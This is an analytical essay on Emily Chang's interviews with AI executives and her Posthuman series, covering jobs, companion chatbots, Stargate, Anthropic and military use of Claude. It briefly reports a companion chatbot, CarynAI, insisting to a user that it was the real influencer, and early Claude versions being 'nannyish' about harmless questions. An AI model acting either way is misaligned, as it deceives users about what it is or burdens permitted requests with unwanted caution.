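Microsoft had reportedly laid off a team that worked on ethical and responsible AI. Chang asked Nadella about this and about a campaign group's charge that companies were in a "race to recklessness". He said the effect of layoffs on people weighed on him, but that ethics and safety were no longer "a side thing" at Microsoft and were now part of designing every product, as performance was. He then asked why people worried so much about chatbots when they accepted recommendations every day from algorithms they didn't understand.

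Nadella's answer that ethics was now everybody's job may have been true, but it needed checking, and Chang moved on to Musk's complaint that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Viewers needed to know who could delay a product and how many people still had time to look for problems. Gebru had cited the loss of ethics teams at Microsoft, Google and Twitch as evidence of a backlash against workers who objected.

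Chang asked whether Microsoft's software would put people out of work, and whether Nadella shared Altman's hope that AI would create enough wealth to send everyone a decent cheque. Nadella joked that he was looking forward to a two-day work week, then cited the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He said some jobs would disappear and some wages would come under pressure, but hospital and shop staff could learn to automate tasks by describing them in plain language, and might earn more for it. The fallacy is a good reason to doubt that work will run out, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular worker's next job will pay as well. Nadella accepted that society would have to watch who lost out.

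With Altman, Chang was quicker to follow up. When she mentioned talk of a "kill switch", a red button for shutting down a dangerous AI, he said he hoped it was clear this was a joke. She asked, "Could you actually turn it off if you wanted to?" Altman said yes, OpenAI could shut down its data centres, but that this wasn't what people meant. He said the real kill switch was a set of safety practices: tests, outside audits and red teams (groups that attack a system to find its faults).

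Altman gave a factual answer to her follow-up, but he also changed the subject. Tests and audits can keep a dangerous model from being released, whereas a kill switch is for one that is already running. Chang remarked that his version was less theatrical and turned to OpenAI's competitors. She could have asked who would give the order and on what evidence. She could also have asked whose data centres he meant, since she had told viewers at the start of the episode that Microsoft supplied OpenAI with servers.

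Near the end, Chang asked for the percentage chance of "the good future versus the bad future". Altman said the chance of a good future was very high but that he couldn't put a precise number on it, and he made fun of people who did. Chang then moved on to what children should study. His reply was less reassuring than it sounded, because someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe could also call the odds of a good future very high. Chang had already noted that Altman had signed statements warning of extinction.

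### Chang's worry about her children

Chang raised one concern with all four executives that summer, speaking as a parent to three of them. She told Murati that she thought a lot about her children having relationships with an AI that had far more time for them than she did. She told Hoffman, "What does worry me as a mom is my kids." She said they might spend more time talking to a chatbot than to her, or let it nudge them into decisions, and asked, "why shouldn't I be terrified of that?" She told Nadella that AI would have "an infinite amount of time to spend with them", and that a relationship with a friendly chatbot could quickly become unhealthy.

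Murati answered that children under thirteen couldn't use ChatGPT and that those under eighteen needed a parent's supervision. Hoffman thought it depended on the relationship, since a chatbot that helped a child reflect might in some ways be better than friends at school. Nadella talked about tutoring and said his daughter had compared Microsoft's chatbot to a study buddy and tutor in one. Chang asked Altman about users in general, and he was the most uneasy. He found emotional attachment to a chatbot strange and didn't want it for himself, but he was reluctant to tell other people what to do.

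Only Altman really addressed attachment as a problem. Chang was worried about a companion that never gets tired or busy, and better content doesn't solve that, because a good AI tutor never gets tired or busy either.

The habit has since become common among adults. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a third of a British sample had used AI for emotional support and social interaction, nearly one in ten of them weekly, according to *Cuddling up to the computer* in the Otago Daily Times. The newspaper also reports that Replika, an app that offers AI companions, has more than 40 million users. These figures don't measure whether the companionship helps people.

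### Pichai, Luckey and Zuckerberg, 2024

Chang interviewed Sundar Pichai again in May 2024, and they discussed the future of search and Google's push to speed up work on its AI models, which it calls Gemini. In 2021 she had asked him how AI might change people's lives in ten years, and by 2024 it was changing Google's main product. Before the 2024 interview, Nadella had told her that Microsoft was a very small player in search and would welcome every inch it gained. Gebru, a former Google employee, had said that if she ran Google for a year she wouldn't release a chatbot version of its search engine, because people relied on search for sound information.

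A week later she published an interview with Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous weapons, which can carry out at least part of a mission without a person steering them. They talked about the war in Ukraine and the culture clash between Silicon Valley and the defence industry. The interview widened her coverage, since her 2023 interviews had been almost entirely about chatbots and software that sorts people.

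Chang then interviewed Mark Zuckerberg in July, when Meta released Llama 3.1, a model that other people could download and run on their own computers. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers. Chang had already heard an argument against releasing models openly from Hoffman. He told her in 2023 that OpenAI had held back its image generator, DALL-E, for four months of safety work and then offered it only through its own systems, so that it could watch for abuses such as sexual images of children. A company that gives a model away can't supervise its use like that. But its customers don't depend on the company's permission, which partly addresses Gebru's fear that everybody would end up renting from a few firms.

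Chang also visited Zuckerberg at Lake Tahoe, where he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, taught her to wakesurf. Scenes like this show viewers more of a person than a studio interview can, but they also tend to make powerful people look likeable. Ozoma's complaint about flattering coverage applies to these scenes even when Chang asks tough questions in the rest of the interview.

### Posthuman

In November 2024 Bloomberg Originals released *Posthuman*, a documentary series that Chang produced and hosted. Pluto TV lists four episodes, which cover robots, relationships with machines, brain implants and wearable devices, and technologies that alter birth, healthcare and death. Chang spent more time with researchers and users for the series than with chief executives.

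In the robot episode, Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Chang that "AI will kill us with love". Columbia Engineering promoted the line in *Roboticist Hod Lipson Featured in New Bloomberg Docuseries* (2024). The episode also features Ameca, a robot with an expressive face. According to Recall's *What Happens When Robots Don't Need Us Anymore?* (2024), a machine-made summary, Ameca has no human emotions, and a language model analyses the conversation and selects a matching facial animation. Contributors disagreed about whether an AI needs a body to become more intelligent than people. One view was that a chatbot can learn a great deal from text alone, but sight and a hand would let it understand physical things from less data.

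Autonomous weapons came up again. American policy was that a person, not a weapon, must be responsible for killing, but contributors feared that governments could lose control of such weapons. The European Union's AI rules exempt military uses. The episode closes with people giving mixed answers about whether they would trust a robot or accept one as a boss.

The episode on companions has the best case studies. Recall's *The Seductive Promise of Love on Demand* (2024) describes Jordan Graham, a 27-year-old who had talked to a Replika companion for three and a half years. Graham credited it with helping her recover from abuse and recognise that she was a woman. She also lived with a human partner she had met during her relationship with the AI. Her story suggests that a chatbot doesn't always replace people, though one user who did well can't show what usually happens.

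CarynAI, a more troubling case, was a chatbot copy of the social media influencer Caryn Marjorie that fans could talk to for a dollar a minute. It earned $72,000 in its first week. In a demonstration, it insisted to a confused user that it was the real Marjorie. Yet a cancer survivor who talked to it late at night, when his family and friends were asleep, said it had helped him. The business model makes Chang's 2023 worry more serious, because a company that charges by the minute earns more when lonely people keep talking. CarynAI had shut down by the time the series came out.

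The companion episode ends with several people considering whether an AI could be a child's best friend. One thought it might be better than excessive screen time for children who struggle socially, as long as they knew it wasn't a person. Another would take all the technology away. Chang didn't choose between these answers, and she didn't give a simple verdict for or against the machines in this episode or the robot episode.

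For the episode on biology, Hossein Rahnama, a visiting professor at MIT, showed how a digital avatar might outlive the person it represents. According to MIT Media Lab's *Posthuman*, his team built an avatar, evidently of Chang, from public material that included her interviews with Natalie Portman and Sheryl Sandberg. Because anyone could misuse such a copy, the team also worked on encryption and a mark of authenticity, like the one on a verified social media account.

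Chang discussed the series on the comedian Larry Wilmore's podcast in December 2024. In The Ringer's *Emily Chang on 'Posthuman' and 'The Circuit'*, she and Wilmore talked about AI in medicine, warfare and mental health, then shared their predictions, hopes and fears.

### AI's share of The Circuit

Most episodes of *The Circuit* are not about AI. MyPodcastData lists 36 podcast episodes between June 2023 and February 2026, not counting a trailer. Judging by their descriptions, seven are mainly about AI: the three from 2023, those with Pichai and Zuckerberg, and two from 2025. The episodes with Luckey, with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, and with three generations of Microsoft's leaders are borderline. AI is therefore the main subject of about a fifth of the episodes, or a little over a quarter if the borderline ones are included. Four are mainly about sport, six about entertainment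 and two about politics. Most of the others concern founders, investors and consumer companies.

*The Circuit* received its first Emmy nomination in 2025 for "Netflix is Betting Big on Latin America", a story unrelated to AI for which Chang travelled to Colombia. The nomination was for arts, culture or entertainment coverage at the News & Documentary Emmys, according to Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Nominated for Four News & Documentary Emmy Awards*. Bloomberg's two awards that year went to other programmes, as Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg wins two Emmys*. The show's second nomination, in 2026, was for science and technology coverage, for Chang's film about an OpenAI data centre in Texas. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg News and DCTV Win News & Documentary Emmy Award* again lists *The Circuit* as a nominee but not a winner.

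## Films on OpenAI's Stargate and on Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Bloomberg released Chang's film about Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI. She made it in Abilene, Texas, one of the project's sites. President Trump had announced Stargate on 21 January, the day after his inauguration. Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would lead it with Sam Altman and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle.

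In *Inside OpenAI's Stargate Megafactory with Sam Altman*, Chang toured the site and a data centre, and asked Altman and Son why they had become partners. Altman described his vision for AI, and Son explained SoftBank's role and investment strategy. The film also covers OpenAI's "Studio Ghibli moment" of March 2025, which helps explain why the company wanted more computers. So many people had ChatGPT redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio that OpenAI had to limit use.

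Much of the film is about doubts. Eighteen consecutive minutes cover energy, risks, a Bloomberg reporter's reflections and the views of Abilene residents. Anja Manuel, an affiliate of Stanford's security research centre CISAC, discussed how uncertainty over tariffs could affect such projects, according to CISAC's *Inside OpenAI's Stargate Megafactory with Sam Altman* (2025). The last chapter is about booms and busts. The effect of AI on jobs gets only a minute and a half.

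The film had more than 2.4 million views by 30 May, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Inside Look at OpenAI’s $500 Billion Stargate Megafactory in Abilene* (2025). Bloomberg advertised both the film and its podcast version, *Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, as an "exclusive first look". The film needed its outside voices because a tour can show that construction is under way, but not whether the partners have the money for the rest or whether customers will ever pay enough to justify it.

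In June 2025 Bloomberg published a longer conversation with Altman from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Bloomberg listed the subjects as Stargate, OpenAI's product plans and ambitions, humanoid robots and Altman's life as a new father. Chatbots mainly threaten office jobs, but a capable humanoid robot could also do physical work. Altman was now a parent, as Chang had been when she questioned AI executives in 2023 and voiced her worries about her children and chatbots.

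### Inside Anthropic

Chang's next long film about an AI lab covered Anthropic, which the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with five others in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela is its president. Chang interviewed Dario at the company's San Francisco headquarters on 30 April 2026, the date given in a photo caption in Egypt Independent. Bloomberg released the 47-minute film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), on 10 June, and a 70-minute interview with Dario alone, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a week later.

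Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Chang asked, "Whose values are being put into Claude?" She also asked how anyone could decide, given how many religions and beliefs there are. The answer was that there is no universal standard, but Anthropic can use documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights. The company had also begun talking to religious leaders about values that different faiths share. One transcript attributes this answer to Dario, but Bloomberg's chapter list for the long interview with him doesn't mention Claude's character, so Daniela may have been the one who answered.

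Chang then asked whether Claude had ever developed a trait that surprised its makers. She heard that early versions could be "nannyish" and express concern for a user who had only asked about the weather. She didn't ask who at Anthropic chooses the documents, or who decides when two principles conflict. That was a missed opportunity for Chang, who wrote *Brotopia* and had argued that it matters who builds AI.

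The narration follows this exchange with the line "Whatever Anthropic is doing with Claude, it seems to be working", and cites the company's soaring revenue. The film most clearly gives Anthropic more credit than it has earned here, because revenue is good evidence that businesses find Claude useful but weak evidence that Claude has good values.

### Leaving OpenAI

Chang asked Dario Amodei what he had disagreed with OpenAI about. He said they had disagreed over safety, but that this alone wasn't a reason to leave, and that he left because of a lack of trust. He said it is very hard to keep working with a company when you feel that people aren't honest and that their values "are not what they say they are". He saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust, and thought it better for each side to go its own way.

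This answer is about 280 words long in the full interview and about 120 in the film. The editors cut his admission near the start that Anthropic also faces hard decisions every day without knowing whether it is getting them right. They also cut his harshest words, about "disturbing patterns of behavior", and his statement near the end that he was at peace with the split and that the market and "the court of public opinion" would settle who was right.

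The shorter version represents Amodei's main point fairly. It is less critical of OpenAI, but it also makes him sound more confident and less competitive than he did in person.

Amodei gives no example of the dishonesty he alleges in either version, and Chang didn't ask for one. The film precedes his answer with Altman's remark that, despite their differences, he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company, but the long interview has no reply from OpenAI. Bloomberg also published a three-minute clip titled *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), which had almost 249,000 views. Despite the title, Amodei described a feeling and left out the events behind it.

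### Holding hands

At an AI summit in India, Amodei and Altman had stood side by side on stage and appeared to refuse to hold hands. Amodei blamed the organisers, saying they had changed the order of the line at the last minute and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had then suddenly told everyone to join hands. When Chang objected, "But everyone else held hands. Come on," he said he didn't know what to tell her.

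She then asked how the public could trust such people to "cooperate on existential risk". Amodei replied that some of them were much more trustworthy than others. He had known Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, for 15 years, and their companies swapped safety ideas all the time. He wanted the trustworthy companies to agree on standards and so force the others to follow. The others would do so partly through imitation, as when one lab takes up another's research, and partly to avoid embarrassment, because a company looks bad if it refuses to do what most of the industry does.

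Reputation can change a company's behaviour, but Amodei's plan works only if most of the industry is already willing and the others care more about looking bad than falling behind. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so their good relations are weak evidence that rivals with less in common would cooperate. Chang moved on to Anthropic's business model without asking what would happen if an untrustworthy company refused.

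Daniela Amodei told Chang that AI companies were trying to learn from social media's mistakes and regulate themselves early, according to Modern Ghana's *Daniela Amodei Warns AI Could Face Fublic Bans If the Industry Missteps* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's caption for a clip.

Fortune reported that AI chiefs called for collaboration on regulation at the G7 summit in June, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei attended. It also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might help labs coordinate a slowdown.

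### Jobs and unrest

In 2025 Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Chang asked, "Is it still 50% or is it higher?" He complained that people cut his warnings down to three seconds and left out his proposals, which included a tax on AI use. He said that he didn't know what would happen, that he had meant the figure to convey "an order of magnitude", and that he was still about as worried as before.

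He argued that AI makes people more productive for a while, because if it does 90% of a job, a worker can concentrate on the other 10% and get ten times as much of it done. Eventually, he said, AI does nearly all of the job, and "then you have to find something else for them to do". Even in the first stage, everyone keeps their job only if customers want ten times as much output.

Amodei thought the second stage was just beginning at Anthropic. AI already wrote all or almost all of the company's code, and it might no longer be making some engineers more productive. Demand was growing for people who combine technical work with talking to customers, but he admitted that not every engineer would suit that role.

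Chang asked Amodei which jobs would disappear, then asked him to imagine the country in five years. With that much unemployment, she said, "is that not how revolutions start?" Judging by Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the conversation then turned to the work people might still do. Her question was only partly about whether enough of that work exists, since people can lose faith in a government while they wait for new jobs to appear. Amodei said the difficulty was "finding them fast enough".

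### Claude and the war with Iran

The most widely reported exchange was about a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations there. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Claude in the Maven Smart System, a platform that suggests targets and speeds up planning. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

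Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the Iran school strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He called the strike terrible but thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

Asked whether he was comfortable with Claude helping to hit more targets and kill people more quickly, he said he supported a more effective American military because strength deters wars, and that policy had to be left "in the hands of the military decision makers". He also argued that AI could help defend Taiwan and avoid a third world war, as long as its use had limits and didn't undermine democratic values.

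The Next Web, in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), objected that Amodei couldn't know whether anyone had obeyed the principle if he didn't know how the military had used the model. That is mostly right. He did say "I think", and he might have known that Maven's procedures require human approval, but he still wouldn't have known whether people followed them on a particular day.

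The pace of the strikes also raises the question of how much human decisions matter. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every minute and a half, and 13,000 by 6 April. Many officers can review targets at once, so these figures alone don't prove that the reviews were careless. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the project behind Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saved them to make more decisions instead of better ones.

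Chaudhry's and Shanahan's comments come from the article by Chang and her colleague Katrina Manson, published the same day as the film. Only Amodei and Chang speak in the long interview.

### Oppenheimer and the risk of collapse

Towards the end, Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Amodei identified instead with Leo Szilard and called for checks and balances. Szilard, a physicist, conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged the American government to study it. He later petitioned against using the bomb on Japan before giving the country a chance to surrender.

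The comparison to Szilard is flattering. Szilard failed partly because he had no control over the bomb, but Amodei runs the company that builds Claude and can decide not to release a model. In that respect he is more like Oppenheimer, and he may have more power than either man had.

Amodei also stood by his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that civilisation will collapse. According to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, he and Chang discussed how nobody would board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right. 25% is too high," Amodei said, adding that Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower. Altman had declined to give Chang a number in 2023.

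People cannot opt out of a risk to civilisation the way a passenger can stay off a dangerous plane. Amodei defends Anthropic's work by arguing that other companies would build the technology anyway, and that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. His defence depends on the second claim, and checking it would require knowing how much faster Anthropic makes its rivals move and how much safer it makes them. The estimate of 10 to 25% measures neither effect.

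### Mira Murati, June 2026

Six days before the Anthropic film came out, Chang interviewed Mira Murati on stage at Bloomberg's technology conference in San Francisco. Murati had left OpenAI and founded the lab Thinking Machines. The interview was Murati's first major public appearance in 18 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*.

In *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), Chang recalled her 2023 interview with Murati and asked about the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman later that year. Murati said she stood by the feedback she had given the board when it asked. She said she then came to think the board's decision could destroy the company, and acted quickly to hold it together. In hindsight, she said, she would have paused to find out about the transition plan, because there wasn't one.

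Chang quoted Helen Toner, a former board member, who had testified that Murati waited "to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that she was the wind. Asked what would have happened if she hadn't acted, Murati said, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded."

Chang also asked, "Should we trust Sam?" Murati gave no personal verdict on Altman, but said that control of AI should "not hinge on one person" and that even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of their decisions. She wanted transparency and shared decision-making that would still work if a trusted leader made a mistake. Her answer exposed a weakness in Amodei's account of cooperation, which depends on knowing which leaders to trust.

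Murati described her new lab's "interaction models" as another way to keep people involved. Most chatbots wait for a person to finish before they respond, and take in nothing new while generating a response. Murati's models process sound, text and video in 200-millisecond pieces, so they can detect an interruption and respond to it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported the lab's first general release on 15 July.

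### Access and independence

Ifeoma Ozoma complained to Chang in 2023 that journalists repeated what technology companies' publicists told them. The Anthropic film is more open to that criticism than the Stargate film, because it relies so heavily on the company's founders. Dario Amodei was hard to get access to that spring. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, compared seeing him to "finding a rare butterfly". Anthropic also had an unusual amount to gain from publicity, since it filed confidentially to go public around the time the film came out.

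One accusation was that Anthropic's warnings were themselves advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) calls this "doom marketing", or presenting a product as so good that it is dangerous. Chang asked Amodei about this accusation in connection with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it was good at hacking. He said that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and that holding it back had hurt the company commercially.

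Critics had also said that freely available models could find the same flaws. Amodei replied that reproducing particular findings wasn't the same as matching everything Mythos could do. He has a point, because it is easier to confirm a flaw when someone has already shown where to look. However, the commercial cost doesn't rule out a marketing benefit, because a company can lose sales and still gain a useful reputation.

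Chang challenged Amodei on subjects that a publicist would have preferred to avoid. He made his admission about Iran in response to her question, and The Next Web based its criticism of him on the answers she got. She was less successful at getting examples or names to support his claims, as with the alleged dishonesty at OpenAI. She already had 70 minutes of him on tape, so more access wouldn't have solved that problem, though one more question might have.

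### Chang's own remarks

Chang seldom gives her opinion of AI directly, but she reveals some of it in these conversations. In 2023 she asked Reid Hoffman whether AI was "the next bubble". In 2026 she described its makers to Amodei as the people building "the most important technology in the world". She was trying to provoke him, so the phrase may overstate her view, but she no longer treated AI as a possible fad.

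She also uses it. She told Amodei that her son had asked to borrow her account for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, and that she had refused: "I need my tokens." (Tokens are the units in which AI companies measure use.)

Chang said she loved writing because it "helps you struggle through ideas", and asked whether people would lose that critical thinking if they let Claude write for them. Amodei was "a little worried" about this too. He used Claude for research and to organise his thoughts, but didn't yet let it write any of his essays' text.
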